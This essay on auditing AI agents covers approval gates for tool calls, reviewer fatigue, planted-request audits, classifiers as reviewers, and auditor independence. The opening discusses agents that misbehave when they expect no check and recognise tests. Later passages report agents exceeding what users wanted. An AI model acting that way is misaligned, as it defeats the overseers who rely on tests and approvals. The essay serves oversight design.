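Tests can help an auditor distinguish an agent that always behaves as intended from one that sometimes misbehaves when it expects no check, provided the two would act differently in those tests. Suppose the auditor sees a 10 per cent chance that an agent is of the second kind, and that such an agent would misbehave in half of the situations where it expects no check. It would have about a 3 per cent chance of behaving well in five independent situations of this kind. If the agent under test behaves well in all five, the auditor's suspicion should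 fall to about 0.35 per cent. But if an agent of the second kind would recognise all five as tests, it would behave well in every one, and the suspicion should stay at 10 per cent.

Technical evidence can rule out other explanations for a good result. Some hardware can prove that a computer is running a particular, unmodified program. This would help an auditor confirm that customers are using the same agent that passed the test. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such proof verifies the integrity of the code but not of the intent. Volkswagen's cars could have passed such a check because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road.

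Volkswagen could describe its second calibration when regulators demanded an explanation, but an agent vendor may have nothing similar to disclose, because training can give a model an aim that nobody wrote down. When a wrong payment would be costly, the auditor should therefore also test the limits that apply to the agent regardless of its aim, such as the payment tool's weekly limit.

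## A worked audit of human approval for agent actions

The approval step should protect the customer whatever the agent's goals are, so an auditor can test it without first working out those goals. The audit below returns to the invoice vendor, whose clerks each face two hundred approval boxes a day. Suppose the standard requires a human to approve each high-risk action and reviewers to stop at least 80 per cent of dangerous requests. The vendor, its results and the 80 per cent figure are invented.

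### What the texts require

The vendor's agent reaches the payment system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools. In the protocol's July 2026 version, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. SHOULD allows a vendor with a considered reason to leave the human out. The human also needs only the ability to refuse, so the clerk, who has the chance to refuse two hundred times a day, meets the requirement.

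The protocol's overview page uses stricter wording, stating that hosts, the applications that run the model, "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". However, this "must" is in lower case, and the Model Context Protocol gives the word its binding meaning only in capitals.

The next version is due on 30 March 2027. Meanwhile, the Model Context Protocol blog has described an experimental extension for file transfers. The host gets the user's approval before it sends a file, but if no user is present, the agent's policy determines whether the file is sent.

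Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It probably doesn't cover an agent that pays a company's suppliers. Under Article 14, high-risk systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

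Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt. A vendor could therefore comply with Article 14 without an approval box, and having one doesn't guarantee compliance.

According to the European Commission, agents that count as high-risk must meet these requirements from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation pushed the deadlines back in July 2026. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Employers can avoid New York City's hiring law with roughly the argument that the draft guidelines rule out.

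A European standard on human oversight should eventually supply more detail. The draft was still confidential in April but came out in August, and the public could comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, deals more directly with humans who only appear to decide. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". For the involvement to be more than a "token gesture", the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

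The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though, on a narrow reading, the agency had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. Under that reading, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have counted as making a decision.

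Article 22 will rarely apply to a company's invoices. It still gives the auditor useful questions about the clerk, such as what the clerk sees, whether they may refuse, and how often a refusal changes anything. None of these texts states what share of bad actions the human has to stop.

### The wording test

To check the wording, the auditor has to establish that every high-risk tool has an approval gate:

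1. The auditor requests the list of tools with the agent's own credentials, because an MCP server may show different tools to callers with different permissions.
2. The auditor classifies each tool by what it can do. Tools can carry labels that describe their behaviour, but applications must not trust those labels unless they come from a trusted server.
3. For each high-risk tool, the auditor finds the setting that holds a call until someone approves it.
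4. The auditor triggers a call to each of these tools in a test account, refuses it, and confirms that nothing happened.
5. The auditor looks for rules that let calls skip the gate.

| Tool | What it can do | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | Opens a document | Not needed |
| Send payment | Moves money | Present above $10,000 |
| Edit supplier | Changes bank details | Present |
| Run script | Runs any program, including one that instructs the bank | Missing |

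The vendor adds a gate to the script tool and passes.

The fifth step needs data from customers as well as from the vendor, because customers often remove gates themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how people use the company's coding agent, which traditionally asked for permission before running a command. By June 2026, 5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command in advance. Another 43 per cent had set rules that allowed nearly as much, such as any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

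An MCP server can also change its list of tools, so the vendor should repeat the check automatically. Even then, a pass only means that dangerous requests appear in an approval prompt.

### What people did with the prompts

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because careful reviewers would approve just as many if only three requests in a hundred deserved a refusal. An auditor has to plant dangerous requests to find out whether users notice them.

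The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run if the tester approved.

The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

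| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only what the classifier let through, they would have caught 6 more commands out of 116, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. These figures assume that fewer prompts would not have made the testers more attentive, which is probably too pessimistic.

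Testers stopped about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to justify making the classifier the default for most individual and team customers. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command couldn't harm anything they cared about. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is a difference between different people. Those who click fastest may also get through the most prompts, and the company doesn't say whether it chose at random when the planted command appeared.

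The company's evidence from real use has a similar problem. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

Still, the gap in the experiment is very large. Even if developers working on their own code rejected such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would approve almost half of them.

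By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. People may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. It does suggest that users read a request more closely when it comes up once per task and gives them something to disagree with. For the invoice agent, a clerk might review a day's proposed payments to one supplier together, and the payment tool would then block anything outside the approved list. Without that block, the clerk would be approving only a description of the agent's intended actions, which the agent may not follow.

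### How reviewing wears reviewers down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through fatigue during a shift. An agent's users must do their own task while judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations, and after enough routine approvals they stop paying close attention.

Over time, someone who only approves work gets worse at judging it because they get less practice at doing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better the machine gets, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it can't handle. A clerk who no longer processes invoices may forget what a normal one from a given supplier looks like.

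Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and doesn't measure reviewers of agents over months. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, but its sessions were too short to test for lost skill.

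In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied primary care clinicians who received computer reminders in their daily work. Each additional reminder in a patient visit made a clinician about 30 per cent less likely to accept one, and repeated reminders separately lowered acceptance. The study found no sign that clinicians became numb to a new alert just because time passed. For the clerk, this suggests that the number and sameness of the boxes matter more than how long the system has been running.

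*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when a system sends its reviewer too many requests. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 per cent. Past a certain point, more review made the system less safe. When the reviewer was sent all 125 test actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer was sent about 64 per cent of the actions.

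The same formula predicts that the invoice clerk would stop about 38 per cent of randomly timed forgeries with two hundred boxes a day, and about 99 per cent with thirty. Those levels are not realistic, because Turan assumed the shape of the decline and that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early on. The simulation is more useful as a warning that an attacker can exploit fatigue. For example, a dishonest supplier could send fifty dull invoices in the morning and the forged one after lunch.

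Turan also had three AI personas label the same 125 actions. The cautious one called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. If human experts disagree that much, an auditor who plants borderline requests will measure the clerks' tolerance for risk as well as their attention. So each planted request should be one that several experienced people would refuse without hesitation.

### Planting fifty dangerous requests

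The auditor prepares fifty false requests, such as an invoice from a regular supplier with a new bank account or a second bill for work the customer has already paid for. Five clerks receive ten each over two working weeks, at random times of day. If the clerks' attention fades during the day, testing them only in the morning would overstate how well they detect false requests.

The auditor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of catch rates reasonably consistent with the result, and passes the vendor only if the whole range lies above 80 per cent. A score of 80 per cent is not enough, because a mediocre team could reach it by luck.

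In the first run, the clerks do as badly as Anthropic's testers, with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, and would stop about 7 of the 50. The interval for that result is about 6 to 27 per cent, so the vendor fails even though every high-risk tool has an approval gate.

The vendor then changes the screen to show the payee, the amount and the supplier's previous bank details. It also groups payments by supplier, so each clerk makes thirty decisions a day. In a second run with fifty new requests, the clerks stop 46. The interval runs from about 81 to 98 per cent, so the vendor narrowly passes. If the clerks had stopped 45, the interval would have started at about 78 per cent and the vendor would have failed.

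This test is hard on good teams. The table shows how often a team would pass if its true catch rate were known, with fifty requests and with two hundred:

| True catch rate | Stops at least 46 of 50 | Stops at least 172 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 2% |
| 90% | 43% | 97% |
| 95% | 90% | Almost 100% |

A team that really stops 90 per cent of dangerous requests would fail the shorter test more than half the time. Planting two hundred requests fixes this, but takes four times as long at the same rate. A scheme could instead let a vendor that narrowly fails the shorter test continue to two hundred requests, provided it sets this rule beforehand and adjusts the pass mark to account for the second assessment.

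The total can also hide a weak reviewer. Suppose four clerks stop all forty of their planted requests and the fifth stops six of ten. The team passes with 46 of 50, but a forged invoice that reaches the fifth clerk is much more likely to get through. These differences also make the interval too narrow, because its calculation assumes the fifty results are independent. The auditor should report the spread between clerks along with the total, and count how many genuine payments the clerks refused.

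Planting fifty forgeries in two weeks also makes forgeries far more common than usual. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30 per cent when they appeared in one image in a hundred. A clerk who caught a fake invoice this morning is probably more alert than one who hasn't seen any since spring, so the audit may overstate the normal catch rate.

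The vendor could address this by planting requests all year. The planted requests would keep the clerks alert as well as test them, and the audit result would describe the process customers actually get. Airport security similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to X-ray screens.

### Keeping the test safe and fair

Anthropic's method is a good model because the danger existed only on the screen. An auditor working with payments needs a few more precautions:

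1. The customer's finance director authorises the test in writing, and only a few people know the dates.
2. The payment tool refuses every planted request, whatever the clerk clicks. The auditor tries this with each request before the test begins.
3. The requests never use a real supplier's account or an address where an unsuspecting person might receive a message.
4. Someone who knows about the test is on call, so that a clerk who spots a forgery doesn't freeze a real supplier's account or ring the police.
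5. Afterwards, the auditor removes the false requests from the customer's books and tells the clerks which ones they were.

Some risk remains. A clerk who has seen several fakes may dismiss a real forgery as another test, so every suspicious request should go through the normal reporting process. In a hospital or a power station, even a short false alarm could hurt someone, so the auditor should use a simulator.

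The clerks' interests matter too. Anthropic's testers had signed up for a study, but an employee can't easily refuse to take part in an audit. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planting known errors to check reviewers, warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They add that people may start working to score well on the measure. Clerks should know that tests will happen during the year, but not when. The vendor and the customer should get the team's overall result and the spread among clerks, without names. If a clerk misses 43 of 50 forgeries while handling two hundred boxes a day, the fault is mostly in the job, and disciplining the clerk won't fix it.

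### Whether a classifier can replace the clerk

After its narrow pass, the vendor proposes to let a classifier approve payments. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it wasn't subject to fatigue. Under the standard, a human shall approve each high-risk action, so the proposal plainly violates the wording. It might not violate the wording of MCP, which makes human involvement only a SHOULD.

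If the purpose is to stop bad payments, the case for the classifier is strong, as long as it passes the same test as the clerks. It could fail that test. A classifier that stops 89 per cent of dangerous requests would reach 46 out of 50 only about a third of the time, but 172 out of 200 about 92 per cent of the time.

The classifier also has to handle harder cases than the clearly dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent, and with so few cases the true figure could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

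Whether a classifier is better than human approval therefore depends on the customer. It would probably do better than a clerk with two hundred boxes to tick, but it may do worse than a small firm's owner who checks three large payments a week. When one clerk misses a type of forgery, a colleague may catch the next one, whereas a classifier may miss it at every customer. A forger can also buy the product and experiment until an invoice gets through.

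Besides catching errors, human approval may serve to obtain the customer's consent. Customers have the right to decide how their money is spent, and a classifier can only estimate what they would agree to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

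But consent doesn't require a click for every payment. People already authorise their banks to make regular payments within limits they have set. A finance director could approve a list of suppliers, bank accounts and maximum amounts, and the classifier could check each payment against that list. A new supplier or a changed account would go to a person for approval, because nobody has yet agreed to it.

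Accountability is harder to replace. With a clerk's name beside each payment, the customer knows whom to ask when something goes wrong, and a classifier can't be held to account. Yet the clerk's name may offer less accountability than it appears to. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, and a clerk with two hundred boxes a day fits the description well. It would be fairer to hold responsible the manager who chose the classifier, set its limits and can switch it off. The standard would have to require that manager to be named and to review a sample of the classifier's decisions.

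For decisions about people, human review may matter even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Someone refused a loan may want a person to listen to an explanation that didn't fit on the form. Where Article 22 allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or the applicant's explicit consent, it still gives the applicant a right to human intervention. A second model would not provide either, however many errors it caught. Supplier payments seldom raise this concern.

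A better design for the invoice agent would probably have a classifier approve payments within limits set by a named manager, and a person approve new suppliers and changed bank details. The clerks would then have perhaps ten decisions a day and time to telephone the supplier. But this design would break the requirement as written, even if it stopped all two hundred planted requests.

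## Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

In most certification schemes, the vendor chooses and pays its auditor. It could choose one who plants fifty false invoices, takes two weeks and may fail it, or one who looks at the approval box, reads the log and passes it in an afternoon.

The quicker auditor can accept the vendor's reading of "approval" without lying, because a click can count as approval. This lets the auditor keep the client and still defend the verdict if anyone asks. The tax advisers in the experiments by Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson did much the same for their clients.

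### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made its more polluting factories submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a randomised trial with the regulator to test what would change if the factory no longer chose or paid its auditor (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

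Some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported, even though the existing rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its licence over an inaccurate report. Most of the factories made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit.

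The trial covered 473 factories in two regions. About half stayed under the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
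4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To measure the difference, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the existing system. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

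| | Existing system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the dust limit, but the colleges found dust above the limit in 59 per cent of their readings. The changes made a false pass about 80 per cent less likely, although auditors still reported suspiciously many dust readings just below the limit.

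Factories under both systems knew the audit dates in advance, so although some may have run more cleanly on the day, that can't account for most of the gap. A few dishonest audit firms can't account for it either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms tended to report higher pollution where the factory had not hired them.

Average factory emissions also fell under the changed system, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off utilities to about one factory in ten. Without the threat of such penalties, more accurate reports might not have led the factories to change anything.

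Because every factory in the changed system got the whole package, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with repeat checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. A scheme that copies only one part of the package is therefore unlikely to achieve an 80 per cent reduction.

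### Repeat checks for agent audits

The Gujarat auditors who invented pollution readings committed fraud, which is worse than interpreting a standard generously. But auditors of AI agents face similar commercial pressure, and giving in to it is safer for them because they can point to the standard's wording.

Repeat checks can reduce the penalty needed to deter lenient audits, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $10,000 a year from the invoice vendor and expects to keep the vendor as a client for five years. If insisting on planted invoices makes the vendor 40 percentage points more likely to leave, being strict costs the auditor $20,000 on average. If a lenient audit has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty has to exceed $2 million to make strictness more profitable. If the scheme repeats 20 per cent of audits and a repeat always exposes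 leniency, a penalty of just over $100,000 is enough.

A repeat audit won't expose leniency if it only covers the same paperwork, because two auditors who both read "approve" as "click" will agree. The scheme has to repeat a measurement. For example, another firm could plant fifty new invoices with the same clerks a week later, before the vendor updates the agent.

A single comparison isn't very informative. If the auditor reports that clerks caught 46 of 50 invoices and they catch 42 in the repeat, chance could easily explain the difference. If the auditor's count is higher by an average of four across ten such comparisons, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The Gujarat scheme also graded auditors on averages, combining the differences for six water pollutants and three air pollutants.

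Random assignment is harder to transfer to agent standards because most of them are voluntary. Gujarat could close a factory that submitted no audit, but a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can move to a scheme that lets it choose. Assignment will probably last only if large customers, insurers or governments insist on it. An auditor picked at random might also know little about the product or advise a competitor, so the scheme should draw from a list of qualified firms and exclude those with a conflict of interest.

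### TRUSTe's privacy seal

A certifier paid per certificate faces the same pressure as an auditor hired by the vendor. TRUSTe, an American company, sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that 5.4 per cent of the certified sites in a sample of more than 500,000 leading websites failed SiteAdvisor's tests of trustworthiness. SiteAdvisor's robots checked downloads for spyware and entered single-use email addresses into websites' forms to see whether spam followed. Edelman discloses being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

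The proposed explanation is adverse selection. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a famous shop does, so dubious sites are especially keen to buy one if the certifier checks very little. Edelman (2006) points out that tough rules are unlikely when certifiers earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better in the comparison.

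TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, saying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides' figures could be correct, since TRUSTe was describing its certification process and Edelman was describing the sites it certified. TRUSTe also said that its standards concerned informed choice about personal data, which a site can offer while sending a great deal of email, though visitors who saw the word "trust" on a seal may have expected more.

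Given this comparison, a customer shouldn't assume a certified vendor is safer than an uncertified one without knowing how hard the certificate is to get. But the comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse, and almost 95 per cent of certified sites raised no such concern.

In November 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with TRUSTe over a simpler failure. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. According to *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said that the missed reviews were less than 10 per cent of those due and involved customers with multi-year contracts.

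TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review, which may well be less than a review costs. The FTC's final order (2015) bars the company from misrepresenting its certification process. The case concerned a broken promise to carry out reviews, so a certifier that did every review on time but barely looked at the websites would have kept it.

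### The Delve allegations

SOC 2 is a widely used American report in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software meant to help companies get these reports quickly. In 2026, an anonymous employee of one of Delve's customers accused Delve of faking the reports.

In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) alleges that the company Delve wrote the test procedures and conclusions before any independent auditor had reviewed the evidence. Of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, 493 were allegedly nearly identical. Delve's software allegedly offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and let them publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work. According to the author, more than 99 per cent of Delve's customers over six months used one of two audit firms, which signed whatever Delve produced.

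According to the author, Delve denied everything when customers asked and blamed jealous competitors. The author was one of a group of unhappy customers who investigated together, so the article is an accusation rather than a finding.

If the accusation is true, Delve's conduct was fabrication rather than creative compliance, and more carefully drafted rules would not have stopped it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose rules govern SOC 2 work, already required auditors to be independent and to reach their own conclusions.

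The article suggests that nobody noticed sooner partly because each customer saw only its own report, as did anyone buying from that customer. The near-identical wording became obvious only after Delve left a spreadsheet open to the public, which let people compare hundreds of reports.

Customers also had little reason to look closely. Deepdelver's company bargained Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000, which included a second certification and a security test. The company then adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. When customers worried that the evidence wouldn't pass, deepdelver says, Delve replied that it had never failed an audit and named its well-known clients. That record should have made the customers more suspicious.

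A certification scheme that receives every report could run this comparison itself. Honest reports share standard phrases too, so the scheme should compare the passages that describe what the auditor tested and found at each company. Two vendors with different agents shouldn't have the same exceptions, dates and sample sizes.

### AIUC as author, tester, certifier and insurer

AIUC writes AIUC-1, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance, roles that other schemes divide. But an outside firm decides whether the vendor conforms. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced in November that it had become an accredited assessor.

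The objection to this arrangement is that AIUC earns more when more vendors pass. It could attract vendors by making a requirement optional or a test easier, and the outside auditor would still find that they conformed. AIUC also tests agents after helping their makers prepare. Writing about AI evaluators in general, Avani Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it evaluates.

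But insurance arguably gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because certifying a dangerous agent leads to claims. Underwriters Laboratories began similarly, with insurers who had to pay for fires. An ordinary auditor loses nothing when a forged invoice gets past a clerk, whereas an insurer may have to cover the payment.

How well this works depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer earns $25,000 a year from certifying and insuring the invoice vendor, and that a useless approval step adds a 5 per cent chance each year of a $1 million loss. If the insurer covers the whole loss, the useless step costs it $50,000 a year on average, so it should refuse the vendor or require a fix. If the policy pays at most $250,000 and leaves the rest of the loss to the customer, the insurer's expected cost is only $12,500 a year, and it still makes money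 by certifying the vendor as it is.

An insurer can also protect itself by adding, say, $50,000 to the premium and letting the vendor keep both the useless box and the certificate. Unless the insurer published its prices, customers couldn't use the certificate to tell this vendor from a careful one. The reply also depends on the company that awards the certificate bearing the loss. If it sells policies that another insurer backs, that insurer needs its own way to check the certificates.

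AIUC-1 dates from 2025, so there has been little time to learn from losses whether the discipline works. In the meantime, AIUC could let an outside firm choose and run some of the tests, and let someone outside its staff approve any change that weakens a requirement.

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

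The pairing brings in accountants, who have professional rules on independence and can lose their standing for breaking them. That is an improvement on a scheme with no such rules. But a company seeking a SOC 2 report hires its own accounting firm, and the Delve allegations concern reports that were supposed to follow the same rules. AIUC-1's quarterly tests also check only the agent. To check the auditors, someone would have to repeat a sample of their work.

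### The White House Accord and Illinois's audit law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to companies that train and deploy the most capable models, not to a small vendor of invoice agents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that a company should have: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump called the voluntary Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

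The September text gave no dates. In December, the six signatories agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, they will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

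Under this wording, a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the 31st, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. Because the January standards are internal, an auditor may be checking a company against requirements that the company wrote.

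Desai criticises the Accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also calls for rules, arguing that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

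Both critics work in the business they want regulated. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and strict entry rules could keep out cheaper competitors. Even so, the worry about undercutting is reasonable, since factories in Gujarat could buy audits for less than the cost of taking the readings. Besides qualifications, a definition of independence should specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, what other business the auditor does with the company, and who can see an unfavourable report.

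Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These developers can't decline an audit, as they could under a voluntary accord. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, so much will depend on how the state judges an auditor's independence and on whether anyone repeats the auditor's tests.

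### Safeguards and what they cost

A scheme that can't yet stop vendors from choosing their own auditors can still repeat some of the tests. Suppose it certifies 60 agents a year, each audit costs $20,000, and repeating the planted-invoice test costs $10,000. Repeating the test for 12 vendors costs $120,000. Spread across all 60 audits, that is $2,000 each, which adds 10 per cent to the price. Repeat tests will probably achieve less on their own than they did in Gujarat, but they give the scheme evidence about which auditors are lenient, which it needs before it can pay auditors for accuracy or remove them.

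| Safeguard | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assign auditors at random | Part of the Gujarat package, which made false passes about 80 per cent less likely | Vendors can't pick a specialist and may leave for another scheme. |
| Pay a flat fee from a central pool | Part of the same package | The Gujarat fee was 45,000 rupees, against an average of about 24,000 before. |
| Repeat a random sample of tests unannounced | Part of the same package | About $2,000 per vendor in the invented example |
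| Pay auditors more for accuracy | Part of the same package, with some non-experimental evidence of a separate effect | Average pay need not rise, but the scheme must repeat tests to measure accuracy. |
| Limit how long an auditor keeps a client | Weak: Gujarat had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. | Each new auditor has to learn the product. |
| Threaten to remove inaccurate auditors | Weak without checks: Gujarat had this rule as well. | Little to write down, more to investigate and prove |
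| Compare reports from different vendors | The Delve leak, if the allegations are true | Low, but someone must hold confidential reports securely. |
| Separate testing, certification and insurance | No direct test | Vendors deal with more firms and probably pay more. |
| Make the certifier bear losses | A precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, but no direct test for agents | Higher premiums, and little effect on losses the policy excludes |
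| Disclose the auditor's other business with the vendor | Desai recommends it, but no trial supports it. | Low for the auditor, but customers have to read and understand the disclosure. |

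## Reaching a verdict when wording and purpose disagree

Even an auditor with nothing to gain from leniency will come across controls that meet a requirement's wording but miss its purpose. Passing such a control leaves the customer unprotected. But if the auditor fails it based on a personal view of the purpose, the vendor can fairly complain that another auditor would have passed it. Courts have long faced this problem, and some of their tests for overruling literal compliance would also work in an audit.

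### Gregory v Helvering and economic substance

In 1928, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the money, but if her company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. American law let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a "reorganization", which included a transfer of assets to another company under the same control. Gregory therefore created a new company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She received the shares, sold them for about $133,000 and reported a smaller, more lightly taxed capital gain.

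In *Gregory v Helvering* (1935), every step Gregory took fitted the statute's definition of a reorganization. The US Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, so her motive did not settle the case. The court asked whether what she did, apart from the tax motive, was what the statute intended. The new company had done no business and existed only to pass on the shares, so the court found no real reorganization. Because the facts were undisputed, nobody had to prove that she had lied.

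Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. Savings in federal income tax don't count towards either condition, and the taxpayer usually has to prove both.

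The doctrine doesn't apply to every tax benefit. Congress offers some tax credits to get people to do things they would not otherwise do. Similarly, a vendor may keep logs only because a standard requires them, and an auditor has no reason to object if the logs work.
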